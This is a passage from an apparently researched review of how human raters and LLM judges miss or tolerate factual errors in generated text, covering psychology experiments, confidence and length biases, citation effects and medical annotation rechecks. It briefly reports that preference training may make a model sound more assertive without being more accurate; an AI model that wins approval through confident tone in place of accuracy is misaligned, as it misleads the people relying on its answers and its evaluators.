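A change in people's willingness to report errors can also look like a change in their ability to see them. Kamas and colleagues had one group of students answer questions and watch for wrong words, while another group only had to press a button for "distorted" or "normal". The group with the single task caught 62% of the faulty questions, compared with 40% for the other group, but also rejected more of the correct questions (11% compared with 5%). On a measure of sensitivity that accounts for these false alarms,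 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the single-task group scored 0.83 and the other group 0.79, a difference that was not significant. The groups also had different options, since only the students who answered the questions could reply "don't know".

An experiment on raters needs correct texts as well as faulty ones. If new instructions make raters report more errors in both, the raters may have become more suspicious without getting better at detecting errors. Missing an error and tolerating it can also be hard to separate, because a rater may have a vague doubt about a fact and let it go.

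### Readers who understand just enough

In *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* (2002), Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues proposed a broader explanation of such failures, arguing that the meaning people take from a sentence is often incomplete or wrong. Ferreira and Patson (2007) compare this "good enough" reading to the quick rules of thumb people use to make decisions.

Some of the evidence comes from sentences whose grammar conflicts with expectations. *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* describes an experiment in which Ferreira asked people who did what in "The dog was bitten by the man". Many named the dog as the biter, which is the more familiar event. A rater might similarly misread a match report that says the weaker team won.

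It also describes studies that are more relevant to omissions. People read a complicated sentence about a meal that a critic, hired by a journal, had tasted in a new restaurant. Leaving out "tasted in the new restaurant" made the sentence ungrammatical, but people rated that version as easier to understand than the complete one. People evidently don't need every part of a sentence to feel that they have understood it, though we can't tell from these ratings whether they noticed the missing words.

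How thoroughly people read depends on what they have to do afterwards. *Good enough processing*, a review of the research since 2002, emphasizes that people often understand a text only as well as they need to in order to respond appropriately and in time. This may matter for raters, who can choose a grade from 1 to 5 based on a general impression of the text, without checking any particular fact. Fluent wording may make that impression more favourable.

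Applying these experiments to text raters is an inference. In the Moses illusion, people compare a question with their memory, whereas a rater usually has a record or reference on the screen, which should make the comparison easier if the rater looks at it. But participants in many of these experiments knew to watch for errors and still missed a large share of them.

### Extra material before the error

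The Moses experiments show that people miss wrong words, but crowding could matter only if they miss more of them when there is more to read or remember. Bohan (2007) tested something close to this in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*. Sixty students at the University of Glasgow read 60 short news stories and answered an opinion question about each. Eight of the questions contained a wrong word. For example, the question after a story about a hijacked plane referred to officials who had to negotiate the demands of the hostages instead of the hijackers.

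Bohan wrote two versions of each faulty question. They had nearly the same content, but a phrase about keeping the passengers safe came before the wrong word in the first version and after it in the second. Readers of the first version therefore had more to keep in mind when they reached the error. The students first answered the questions and circled any errors they noticed. Then they reread some of the stories with instructions to look for errors.

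| Stage | Extra phrase after the error | Extra phrase before the error |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed while answering | 10% | 10% |
| Noticed only when looking for errors | 30% | 21% |
| Total | 40% | 31% |

The extra phrase reduced error detection by nine percentage points, and the whole drop occurred when the students were deliberately looking for errors. On the first reading, the students may have noticed too few errors for a difference to show. The figures also depend on memory, because Bohan counted an error as noticed if the student said, after seeing the explanation, that they had noticed it.

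An earlier test of the idea found a much larger gap. In a conference abstract, *Degrees of processing and memory load*, Bohan, Sanford and Newlands report that people recognized 97% of errors in the easier questions and 52% in the harder ones. The abstract does not give the number of participants or how they recorded their answers. Because the gaps differ so much, at 9 and 45 points, the experiments are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

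In *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2005) showed people a passage twice, sometimes with one word changed, which is more like comparing an output with a reference. People noticed fewer changes when the sentence was more demanding, although a separate experiment confirmed that people still understood such sentences. A rater may therefore understand a dense text and still overlook a wrong value in it.

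Bohan moved a phrase, and Sanford and colleagues changed how demanding the sentences were, but none of these experiments varied the number of facts. A sentence with eight slots probably puts a similar strain on a rater, but the rater can reread it as often as necessary, which would reduce the strain.

Drawing attention to the right place helps somewhat. In a related experiment that Bohan describes, students looking for errors found 60% of them in plain text, 61% when an irrelevant word was in bold, and 69% when the wrong word was in bold. This is one reason to expect that a real rater would still miss some errors in the highlighting experiment above.

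### Rare errors

A good system makes few errors, so a rater may read many correct texts before a faulty one. When people search pictures for a target, they are more likely to miss it if targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of the pictures, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

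The gap was much larger in a game whose players searched for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

When errors are rare among many facts, raters may both miss them and, in a sense, tolerate them. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that when targets are rare, people seem to stop searching sooner and to demand more evidence before reporting one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to mind wandering, which probably also affects raters who check hundreds of similar texts, such as hotel confirmations.

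The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them, but this also increased false alarms. Rare targets are not always missed more often, though. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

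If text raters behave like the people in Wolfe's experiment, researchers will underestimate the error rates of the best systems by the largest proportion. Suppose a system makes an error in 10 of 1,000 texts and raters miss 30% of those errors. Its measured error rate would be 0.7% instead of 1%. If a bad system made errors in 500 of the texts, raters would miss only 7% of them.

Rarity might also explain part of a crowding effect. When there is one error among three facts, a third of the rater's comparisons turn up a problem, but with one among ten only a tenth do, so the rater may come to expect a match each time. This goes well beyond the experiments, which varied how often a whole picture contained a target. Searching a picture also differs from reading, although *Errors in visual search*, by Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, mentions looking for typos in a manuscript as an example of visual search.

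### When one error hides another

Radiologists have long known that after they find one abnormality in an image, they are more likely to miss another. This effect, called satisfaction of search, is a counterexample to the assumption of independent noticing, which is that finding one error has no effect on finding the next. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of research on the effect, including laboratory studies in which people search for letters. One explanation is that people stop looking, and *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this from an experiment with faint faces hidden in nature scenes.

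If raters stop checking after they find one factual error, their error counts and span annotations will omit any remaining errors. A yes/no verdict is unaffected, because one error is enough to fail the text.

A harmless error may also draw attention away from a serious one. Hsu and Kaiser (2025), in *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, added a typo or left out a word in questions like the one about Moses. Their results suggest that this extra error distracted people from the wrong name. They found no clear evidence that a typo made readers more careful. A rater who scores both fluency and accuracy could therefore miss a factual error because of a grammar mistake.

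*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) looked for a similar effect in AI systems that review scientific papers. Each test copy contained four planted errors. The systems found 47% of errors when the worst of the other three in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The drop of about 5 points from clear to blatant could easily be chance, because the 95% interval ran from a drop of 11.8 points to a rise of 1.2.

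Every copy had four errors, so the comparison cannot show whether the mere presence of other errors matters. A direct test would put each error in its own copy, which would take 12 copies per paper instead of three. Even for five papers, the extra reviews would have cost about as much as the study's entire astrophysics benchmark. Running the same test with human raters would be much cheaper if the generated texts were short.

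### What voting does to missed errors

Whether a majority vote catches more errors than a single rater depends on how often each rater notices errors. If each of three raters notices an error with chance r, independently of the others, the chance that all three miss it is (1 − r)³, and the chance that at least two notice it is 3r²(1 − r) + r³.

| Recall of each rater | All three miss the error | A majority catches it |
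|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 90% |

A majority vote helps when most raters would notice the error, but when most would miss it, the few correct reports are outvoted. Adding raters then makes detection less likely. With a recall of 0.2, a majority of five catches the error only 6% of the time. Averaging the verdicts, as Chuklin and colleagues did, lets a single rejection lower the score, but a faulty text still gets full marks if all three raters miss the error, which happens 51% of the time at the same recall.

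Majority voting can make an error among many facts even easier to miss. If three raters each check three facts at random, all of them find the error in a three-fact text. In a ten-fact text, each rater finds it 30% of the time, but a majority finds it only 22% of the time.

These calculations assume that raters miss errors independently. Li and colleagues tested a related assumption by showing people the same search pictures twice. Each of 19 people looked for a letter T among Ls in 300 pictures, half of which contained a T. If misses are random, the chance of missing the same target twice is the product of the two miss rates, or 1% if both rates are 10%. If some targets are impossible for a person to find, double misses are more common, up to 10% in this example.

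*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* found that misses were almost entirely random when people searched pictures of clear white letters. In harder pictures, with letters of varying brightness on a noisy background, people missed some of the same targets repeatedly. They missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected by chance.

Researchers could use the same method on text raters by mixing repeated texts into a long session. If m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates on the first and second reading and m₁₂ is the rate of double misses, the share of errors that a rater never finds is

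d = (m₁₂ − m₁m₂) / (1 − m₁ − m₂ + m₁₂)

Suppose a rater misses 20% of errors on each of two readings and 8% on both. Then d, the share of errors the rater always misses, is 0.04 / 0.68, or about 6%. The rater misses the remaining errors at random, about 15% of the time. The formula assumes that the rater doesn't remember the text from the first reading, which is more doubtful for a booking confirmation than for a field of letters.

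Li and colleagues compared two looks by the same person, but different raters can also share blind spots. Suppose a quarter of the errors are fairly obvious, with a recall of 0.8, and nobody notices the rest. The average recall is still 0.2, but all three raters miss an error 75% of the time, compared with 51% if they missed errors independently, and a majority catches it 22% of the time instead of 10%. Shared blind spots therefore make a majority vote catch more errors than independence would predict, but they make it less useful to keep every error that anyone reports. Extra raters can recover errors that one person missed through inattention, but to catch an omission that nobody looks for, the researcher has to make raters go through the record slot by slot.

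## How fluent, confident and long answers hide errors

Checking a fact takes effort, but a rater can judge grammar, tone and length at a glance. Suppose a system writes "The Copper Kettle has proudly served Italian food by the river since 1987." The sentence is grammatical and sounds confident. To check the date, a rater has to look for it in the record and, if it isn't there, search the web or mark it as unsupported. A rater who checks only some of the facts still has to judge the whole text, and may do so by how well it reads.

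### Why text that reads easily seems true

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to take in, and they call this ease processing fluency. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this finding to people who rate generated text. The psychology it cites, including Reber and Schwarz (1999) and Brashier and Marsh (2020), traces the ease to sources such as clear presentation, repetition and familiarity. A statement can even seem truer when a native speaker says it than when someone with a foreign accent does.

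Elangovan and colleagues also connect this problem with the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises people's ratings of separate qualities. A rater who likes the writing may give a high accuracy score without having checked the facts. They consider graded scales especially risky for accuracy and completeness, which require detailed inspection. Yet 9 of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used such scales for these qualities. Their paper presents an argument, not an experiment, so the evidence has to come from studies of raters at work.

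### Raters and confident text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran two experiments with crowd workers. In one, the workers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models and the rest by people. One group answered yes or no to whether each text had any of ten faults:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
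- stepping outside a chatbot's role, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- inconsistency, meaning that the text misrepresents something in the request
- self-contradiction

A separate group scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how many points each fault took off the quality score. Six of the ten faults lowered it, and the other four were rare. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

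The small penalty for factual errors could reflect missed errors as well as tolerance. The people who scored quality may not have noticed the errors. The second experiment suggests that the people who labelled errors also overlooked many, so the "correct" texts in the regression probably included many faulty ones, which would shrink the measured penalty. Refusals don't have this problem because they are easy to see. Raters' chance-corrected agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

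Raters also showed a sign of the halo effect in reverse. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different request. A summary of the wrong article can be entirely true, and the instructions told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked these responses as factually wrong more often.

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions about style. Some instructions told a model to answer cautiously, as if it didn't know the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Others asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers judged 1,500 of these texts without seeing the instructions, and the researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each type of error. The table gives the share of texts that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

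| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column is the crowd's recall if every text they marked really had an error. The pattern for inconsistency was similar. Crowd workers reported it in 2.6% of assertive texts, while the researchers reported it in 19.3%. For cautious texts, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

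Individual raters probably had higher recall than these figures, because the researchers took the most common answer from four raters, so an error that only one of them noticed did not count as caught.

The researchers' percentages are also based on few texts. They are consistent with 6 faulty texts out of 48 in the cautious style and 14 out of 57 in the assertive one, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that crowd workers report fewer errors in assertive texts even when nothing suggests the texts are more accurate, but it doesn't establish that assertive texts contain more errors.

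The 57% for cautious texts may make the raters look more accurate than they were. A hesitant tone might have made them suspicious of correct texts too, in which case some of the 7.1% would be false alarms.

The pay suggests that raters did little checking. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 0.60 pounds for each pair of responses, a median of over 13 pounds an hour. The typical rater therefore spent less than three minutes per pair reading the request and both responses, looking up the facts and checking each response for seven kinds of error.

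Crowd workers also missed repetition in the assertive texts, which they could have noticed without looking anything up. They reported it in only 1.2% of these texts, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Without a style instruction, the figures were much closer, at 3.2% and 5.1%. Effort therefore isn't the whole explanation, and a confident tone may make people read less critically in general.

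More assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more assertive, but tone also seems to have some effect of its own. When hidden instructions changed the tone, assertive answers scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and cautious answers scored lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make answers shorter, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

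If people reward confidence, training a model on their preferences could make it more confident without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. It was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score, but the models also differed in other ways.

### Wrong answers against short or clumsy ones

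Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in the answers, so they knew which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited any that lacked the intended fault. Some versions were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some were correct but in poor English. Each type was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. One answer with major errors recommends drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress and taking up "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

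A total of 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, as did GPT-4 and Claude 1. Twenty people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 pairs. The results are Elo ratings, as in chess. Every version starts at 1000, and the expected score of version A against version B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half.

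| Version | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Length affected the crowd workers' ratings more than factual accuracy did. Based on those ratings, the long correct answer would score 59% against an equally long one with several major errors, but 67% against a correct answer half as long. Experts did better. Based on their ratings, the long correct answer would score 83% against the one with major errors, which they also rated well below the ungrammatical but correct answer.

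The crowd ratings are weak evidence of what the raters were thinking. The crowd barely agreed with the experts more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.08), and careless clicking would pull all the ratings towards 1000. Some preference for length was also legitimate, because "level of detail" was one of the criteria. Still, flute yoga is absurd enough to notice without a search, so the effort of looking things up can't fully explain the ratings.

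Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to justify its choices and found that it sometimes tolerated errors it had detected, preferring an answer with several major errors to a short correct one. When they asked about accuracy separately, GPT-4 rated the short correct answer (1158) far above the long one with several minor errors (993), reversing its overall ranking. Asking separately didn't help the crowd workers, who rated short answers with major errors at 955 for accuracy and short correct ones at 963. Either they hadn't noticed the errors or they weren't trying to.

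GPT-4 and Claude 1 are now old models, so their ratings are weak evidence about current LLM judges. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared a GPT-4 judge with human raters in ten Indian languages. Both slightly favoured longer answers, people a little more than GPT-4. When human annotators had found hallucinations in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time and people did so 53% of the time. Picking a winner isn't always a mistake in these cases, since one bad answer can be better than another.

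### Programmers who could test the answers

The crowd workers in these studies had little reason to care about the facts, but programmers care whether code works and can run it to check. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The programmers could search the web, except Stack Overflow, and all tested code from at least one answer.

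The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study still failed to recognize a wrong answer 39% of the time. In interviews, seven blamed the logical, comprehensive and readable explanations, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. However, the study found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooked errors. People often don't know why they missed something, so these reasons are only suggestive. Each programmer also had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which left about four minutes for each pair of answers.

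The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so if the programmers had ignored correctness, about 63% of these choices would have been wrong. With so few choices, 77% isn't clearly different from 63%, but there is no sign that correctness guided them when they chose ChatGPT. Overall, they did notice a difference in correctness, rating human answers 4.41 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.21.

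### Longer explanations of the same answer

Longer answers usually contain more information, so a preference for them may be reasonable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by varying the explanation while keeping the answer the same. In the main experiment, 179 people read a question, a model's answer and an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or only a statement of the model's confidence (about 9 words).

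People trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer and when it began with "I am sure" instead of "I am not sure". The longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only the statement of certainty. Both figures are close to chance (50%), and the difference between them was not meaningful.

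This is cleaner evidence than a preference study provides, but it concerns people who mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. On the trivia questions, the instructions also forbade them to look anything up. The evidence therefore shows how impressions affect people's judgments when they don't check the answers.

People can be overconfident even when they have evidence to consult. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, a 2023 study of people checking claims, participants who had help from retrieved passages or a model's explanations reported an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgement was wrong. The time people took correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.10). Researchers therefore can't assume that confident or slow raters are careful.

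### References that support nothing

Newer chatbots search the web and cite sources, which gives raters another sign of quality that is easy to see but slow to check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 2025 version of DeepSeek R1. They tended to judge credibility by the number of references, and gave good scores to dense answers whose sources were irrelevant or inaccessible. They also confused criteria, for instance by treating shallow answers as incorrect.

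One of the study's examples is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education, and no evaluator objected to Gemini's reply. But Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed other UNESCO work. Oliveira and colleagues regard the list as misleading speculation, though an evaluator could reasonably accept it. All the participants belonged to the research team, and three evaluators are too few to show how common such lapses are.

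Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found a similar pattern in a much larger dataset of about 12,000 votes by users who had asked a question and compared two anonymous answers from models with web search. Length and number of citations were both associated with winning, with coefficients of 0.334 and 0.209, where 0 means no association. In a subset of roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones.

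The users voted for the answer they preferred rather than rating accuracy, and the associations don't prove that the citations changed anyone's vote. Some users may have opened a link, found it irrelevant and preferred the answer anyway. The study can't separate them from users who never opened the links.

Specialists seem less swayed by length or the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) collected votes from researchers on answers to scientific questions. Length was only weakly associated with their votes (coefficient 0.141), and they preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found no significant preference for length. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win for each standard deviation increase in its number of citations. The study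 also used four LLM judges, which, unlike the human voters, had no access to the cited sources. Two of them, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, strongly favoured longer answers.

Hou and colleagues also accounted for how much content each answer had that the competing answer lacked. Researchers preferred answers with more of this unique content, so their apparent preference for longer answers may partly be a preference for more information.

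These newer studies measure preferences or describe a few evaluators, and don't measure how many errors a citation hides. A direct test would vary truth and style separately. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which deals with LLM judges, includes an example that would suit such a test. The correct answer says plainly that nothing in particular happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%, and the wrong one cites an invented 2021 paper to claim that the phone dies. Human raters could judge true and false answers, each with and without a citation. If the citation raised acceptance of only the false answer, it would be hiding the error. If it raised acceptance of both equally, raters would have become more trusting in general, though they would also miss more errors.

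### When length and confidence are signs of quality

A text that expresses five slots is usually longer than one that expresses three, so a rater who favours longer texts will tend to penalize omissions even without checking the record. Length bias therefore can't explain why the French raters gave full marks to the incomplete Amsterdam booking.

Raters' preference for length also has limits. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem. In *Search Arena*, the length coefficient for simple factual questions was 0.156, less than half the overall figure. Complex language may even go with fewer factual errors. In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues found errors in 18.6% of the complex texts and 25.0% of the simple ones, though the samples were small.

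Confident or hesitant wording is useful when it matches the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the two matched, such as those where "I am not sure" accompanied a low-confidence answer. People then told right answers from wrong ones more accurately than they did with the models' ordinary explanations.

Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and sounds confident in 90% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones. A rater who never checks anything and rejects every hesitant answer will catch 14 of the 20 errors but also reject 8 right answers. If a hidden instruction then makes the model sound confident every time, the same rater will accept all 100 answers, including the 20 wrong ones.

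## How many errors turn up when annotators' work is rechecked

Hosking and colleagues annotated a sample of texts themselves to estimate what crowd workers had missed. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the second reading, and a second reader can overlook the same errors as the first. Some researchers have therefore used an LLM judge to propose errors that the first raters did not mark, and asked other people to decide which of these are real.

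In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) applied this method to chatbot answers about medicine. An individual annotator marked only about a fifth of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed.

### How the medical recheck worked

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions that patients or parents might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. In 140 cases they had told the model to slip in a factual error. A program split each answer at its line breaks into sections, about eight per answer on average. The work then went through four steps:

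1. **First pass.** Twenty annotators took part: eight medical professionals, six students training for medical jobs and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole from 1 to 3, then marked any section that was factually wrong or that misstated how certain, risky or urgent something was. Most answers had at least two annotators.
2. **LLM judge.** GPT-5 read the sections that contained claims and reported whether each had a factual problem, with a short reason.
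3. **Selection.** The researchers picked out 834 sections. The annotators had disagreed about 402 of these, and only GPT-5 had flagged another 389. In 35 more, the model should have planted an error but nobody had reported one. The annotators had flagged the last 8 and GPT-5 had not.
4. **Adjudication.** A general practitioner and a fact-checker each judged every selected section. The practitioners relied on what they already knew, while the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence.

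Sections outside the selection kept the label that the annotators had agreed on, which was almost always "no error".

### About one error in five

The results depend a little on who had the last word:

| Adjudicators | Annotators' precision | Annotators' recall | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 87% | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| Fact-checkers | 75% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

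The annotators' figures are for one person working alone. Annotators were usually right when they marked an error, so their main problem was missing errors. With recall this low, a majority vote would have caught even fewer errors than a single annotator.

Annotators marked errors in about 10% of the sections they judged. After adjudication, about 40% of sections were faulty according to the medical experts, and 35% according to the fact-checkers. A researcher with one annotator per answer would therefore have underestimated the error rate by a factor of about four. These rates aren't typical of chatbots, because the study included planted errors and defined errors broadly.

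Measured against the medical experts' verdicts, the medical professionals had a recall of only 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups read different sections, so the ranking may not be reliable. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals may have done worst because they could rely on memory, whereas the other two groups had to find at least one source for each answer. Missed errors are not limited to cheap crowd work. Low recall is not inevitable, though, since Thomson and Reiter's basketball annotators achieved more than 81% on a very different task.

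Annotators may have tolerated some of the unmarked errors rather than missed them. The guidelines defined a correct section as one "sufficiently accurate to share with the patient or caregiver". An annotator who noticed a slightly wrong percentage could reasonably pass a section under that definition, but the adjudicators had to count even minor inaccuracies as errors.

In 35% of their first verdicts, before they had read anyone's comments, the medical experts said the section contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. Tolerance is a poor explanation for errors this serious, because an annotator who noticed one had no good reason to let it pass.

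Another possible cause is that the guidelines told annotators to expect many, if not most, sections to be accurate. This may have made them less watchful, as can happen when people search for rare targets. However, GPT-5's prompt also described errors as fairly rare, and GPT-5 still found far more than the annotators did.

### The same judge at 2% and 90% precision

Researchers use labelled texts like these to test programs that detect errors. If the labels leave out real errors, a program that finds them is marked as raising false alarms.

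In Cecil and Freedman's study, all the annotators agreed on 1,339 sections and found an error in only six of them. GPT-5 flagged five of those six, a recall of 83%, but it flagged so many other sections that its precision was 2%. A developer who tested GPT-5 only on these 1,339 sections would have rejected it as a detector. Once adjudicators had ruled on the disputed sections, the precision of the same output was 90%.

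The 2% is an extreme case, because a rule of unanimity throws out every section where one annotator saw an error and another didn't. But labels from a single annotator would also be misleading. If the detector's false alarms never match the labels by chance, then

measured precision = true precision × share of the detector's correct finds that the labels contain

If 90% of a detector's flags are correct but the annotator marked only 21% of those errors, the detector's precision measured against the annotator's labels is 0.90 × 0.21, or about 19%. The developer would wrongly conclude that about four out of five flags were false alarms.

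### Top ratings for answers with errors

Cecil and Freedman also compared the rating of each whole answer with the share of its sections that contained an error. The correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean that ratings fell at a constant rate as the share of faulty sections rose, and 0 would mean no relation.

Most answers with at least three sections and the highest possible average rating had at least one faulty section, and several had faults in more than half their sections. Shorter answers with an error in every section were most often rated "fully accurate".

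The rating scale had a middle grade for answers that were mostly accurate but had some errors, so an annotator who noticed a small mistake could have recorded it there. The annotators also failed to mark most errors when they went through the sections one by one. Both facts suggest that missed errors explain much of the weak correlation. Researchers could test this more directly with the released data by counting how often the same annotator marked a section as wrong and still gave the whole answer full marks, which would be clear cases of tolerance.

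### Doubts about the adjudicators

Recall of 21% is only meaningful if the adjudicators were right, and there are several reasons for doubt.

After giving a first verdict, the medical experts read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5. Those who had seen no error, or who had wanted to do more research, then answered again. This time they were asked to judge the section "assuming the comments are correct", which comes close to giving them the answer. The experts found an error on first reading in 65% of their verdicts, and only after reading the comments in another 20%. If we discard all of those later verdicts and assume, generously, that the annotators had missed every error in them, the annotators' recall rises from 21% to about 27% (21 × 85/65).

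The adjudicators also counted some problems that the annotators had not been looking for. Under the guidelines, annotators didn't have to verify references, and they had no option to mark a section for missing information. Yet 21% of the sections that the medical experts judged faulty had a comment about a citation, and 22% had one about missing information. Many of these sections may have had other errors too, but even if we remove all of them and again assume that the annotators had missed every one, recall rises only to 21/57, or 37%.

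Making both corrections, with no overlap between them, would give 63%. That is far too high, because the annotators did report many citation errors. Between 21% and 29% of each group's comments were about citations. The true figure is probably much closer to 21% than to 63%, but it depends on what counts as an error.

Adjudicators also often disagreed with each other. Two medical experts judged the same section in 114 cases and agreed in 81% of them. Because nearly all their shared verdicts were "error", the chance-corrected agreement was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, and medical experts agreed with fact-checkers 73% of the time. A different set of adjudicators would therefore have produced a somewhat different list of errors.

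All the adjudicators knew that earlier reviewers had disagreed about the sections, which may have made them readier to find fault. Mixing in a random sample of sections that everyone had passed would have shown how often adjudicators see errors in such text, and how many real errors both the annotators and GPT-5 had missed.

GPT-5 had an advantage of its own, because its flags helped decide which sections went to adjudication. Real errors it found could therefore enter the list of errors, while a new detector might find real errors missing from that list. To measure this advantage, Cecil and Freedman ran the same prompt nine more times with GPT-5 and nine times with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Against the medical experts' verdicts, median recall was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini, with precision of 82% and 83%. The original run therefore had a slight advantage, but both models still found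 about three times as many errors as an individual annotator.

The list is probably incomplete too. GPT-5 flagged only about half of the 402 sections that the annotators disputed. If it also caught about half of the errors that no annotator noticed, nearly as many as it found would remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because some of the disputed sections had no error and GPT-5 correctly left them unflagged. Any undiscovered errors would make the true recall of both the annotators and GPT-5 lower than the table shows.

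### Clinicians' labels in MedExpert

Cecil and Freedman used MedExpert, a dataset from another research group, to see whether the problem was limited to their own annotators. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as containing 540 questions and answers on mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians in those specialties highlighted the incorrect passages and explained the errors.

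Cecil and Freedman took 124 sections where GPT-5 disagreed with the clinicians' labels and gave them to medical experts. The experts' verdicts went against both sides:

| Source of the disagreement | Sections | Experts found an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 flagged an error, the clinicians hadn't | 65 | 51 (78%) |
| The clinicians had marked an error, GPT-5 hadn't | 59 | 32 (54%) |

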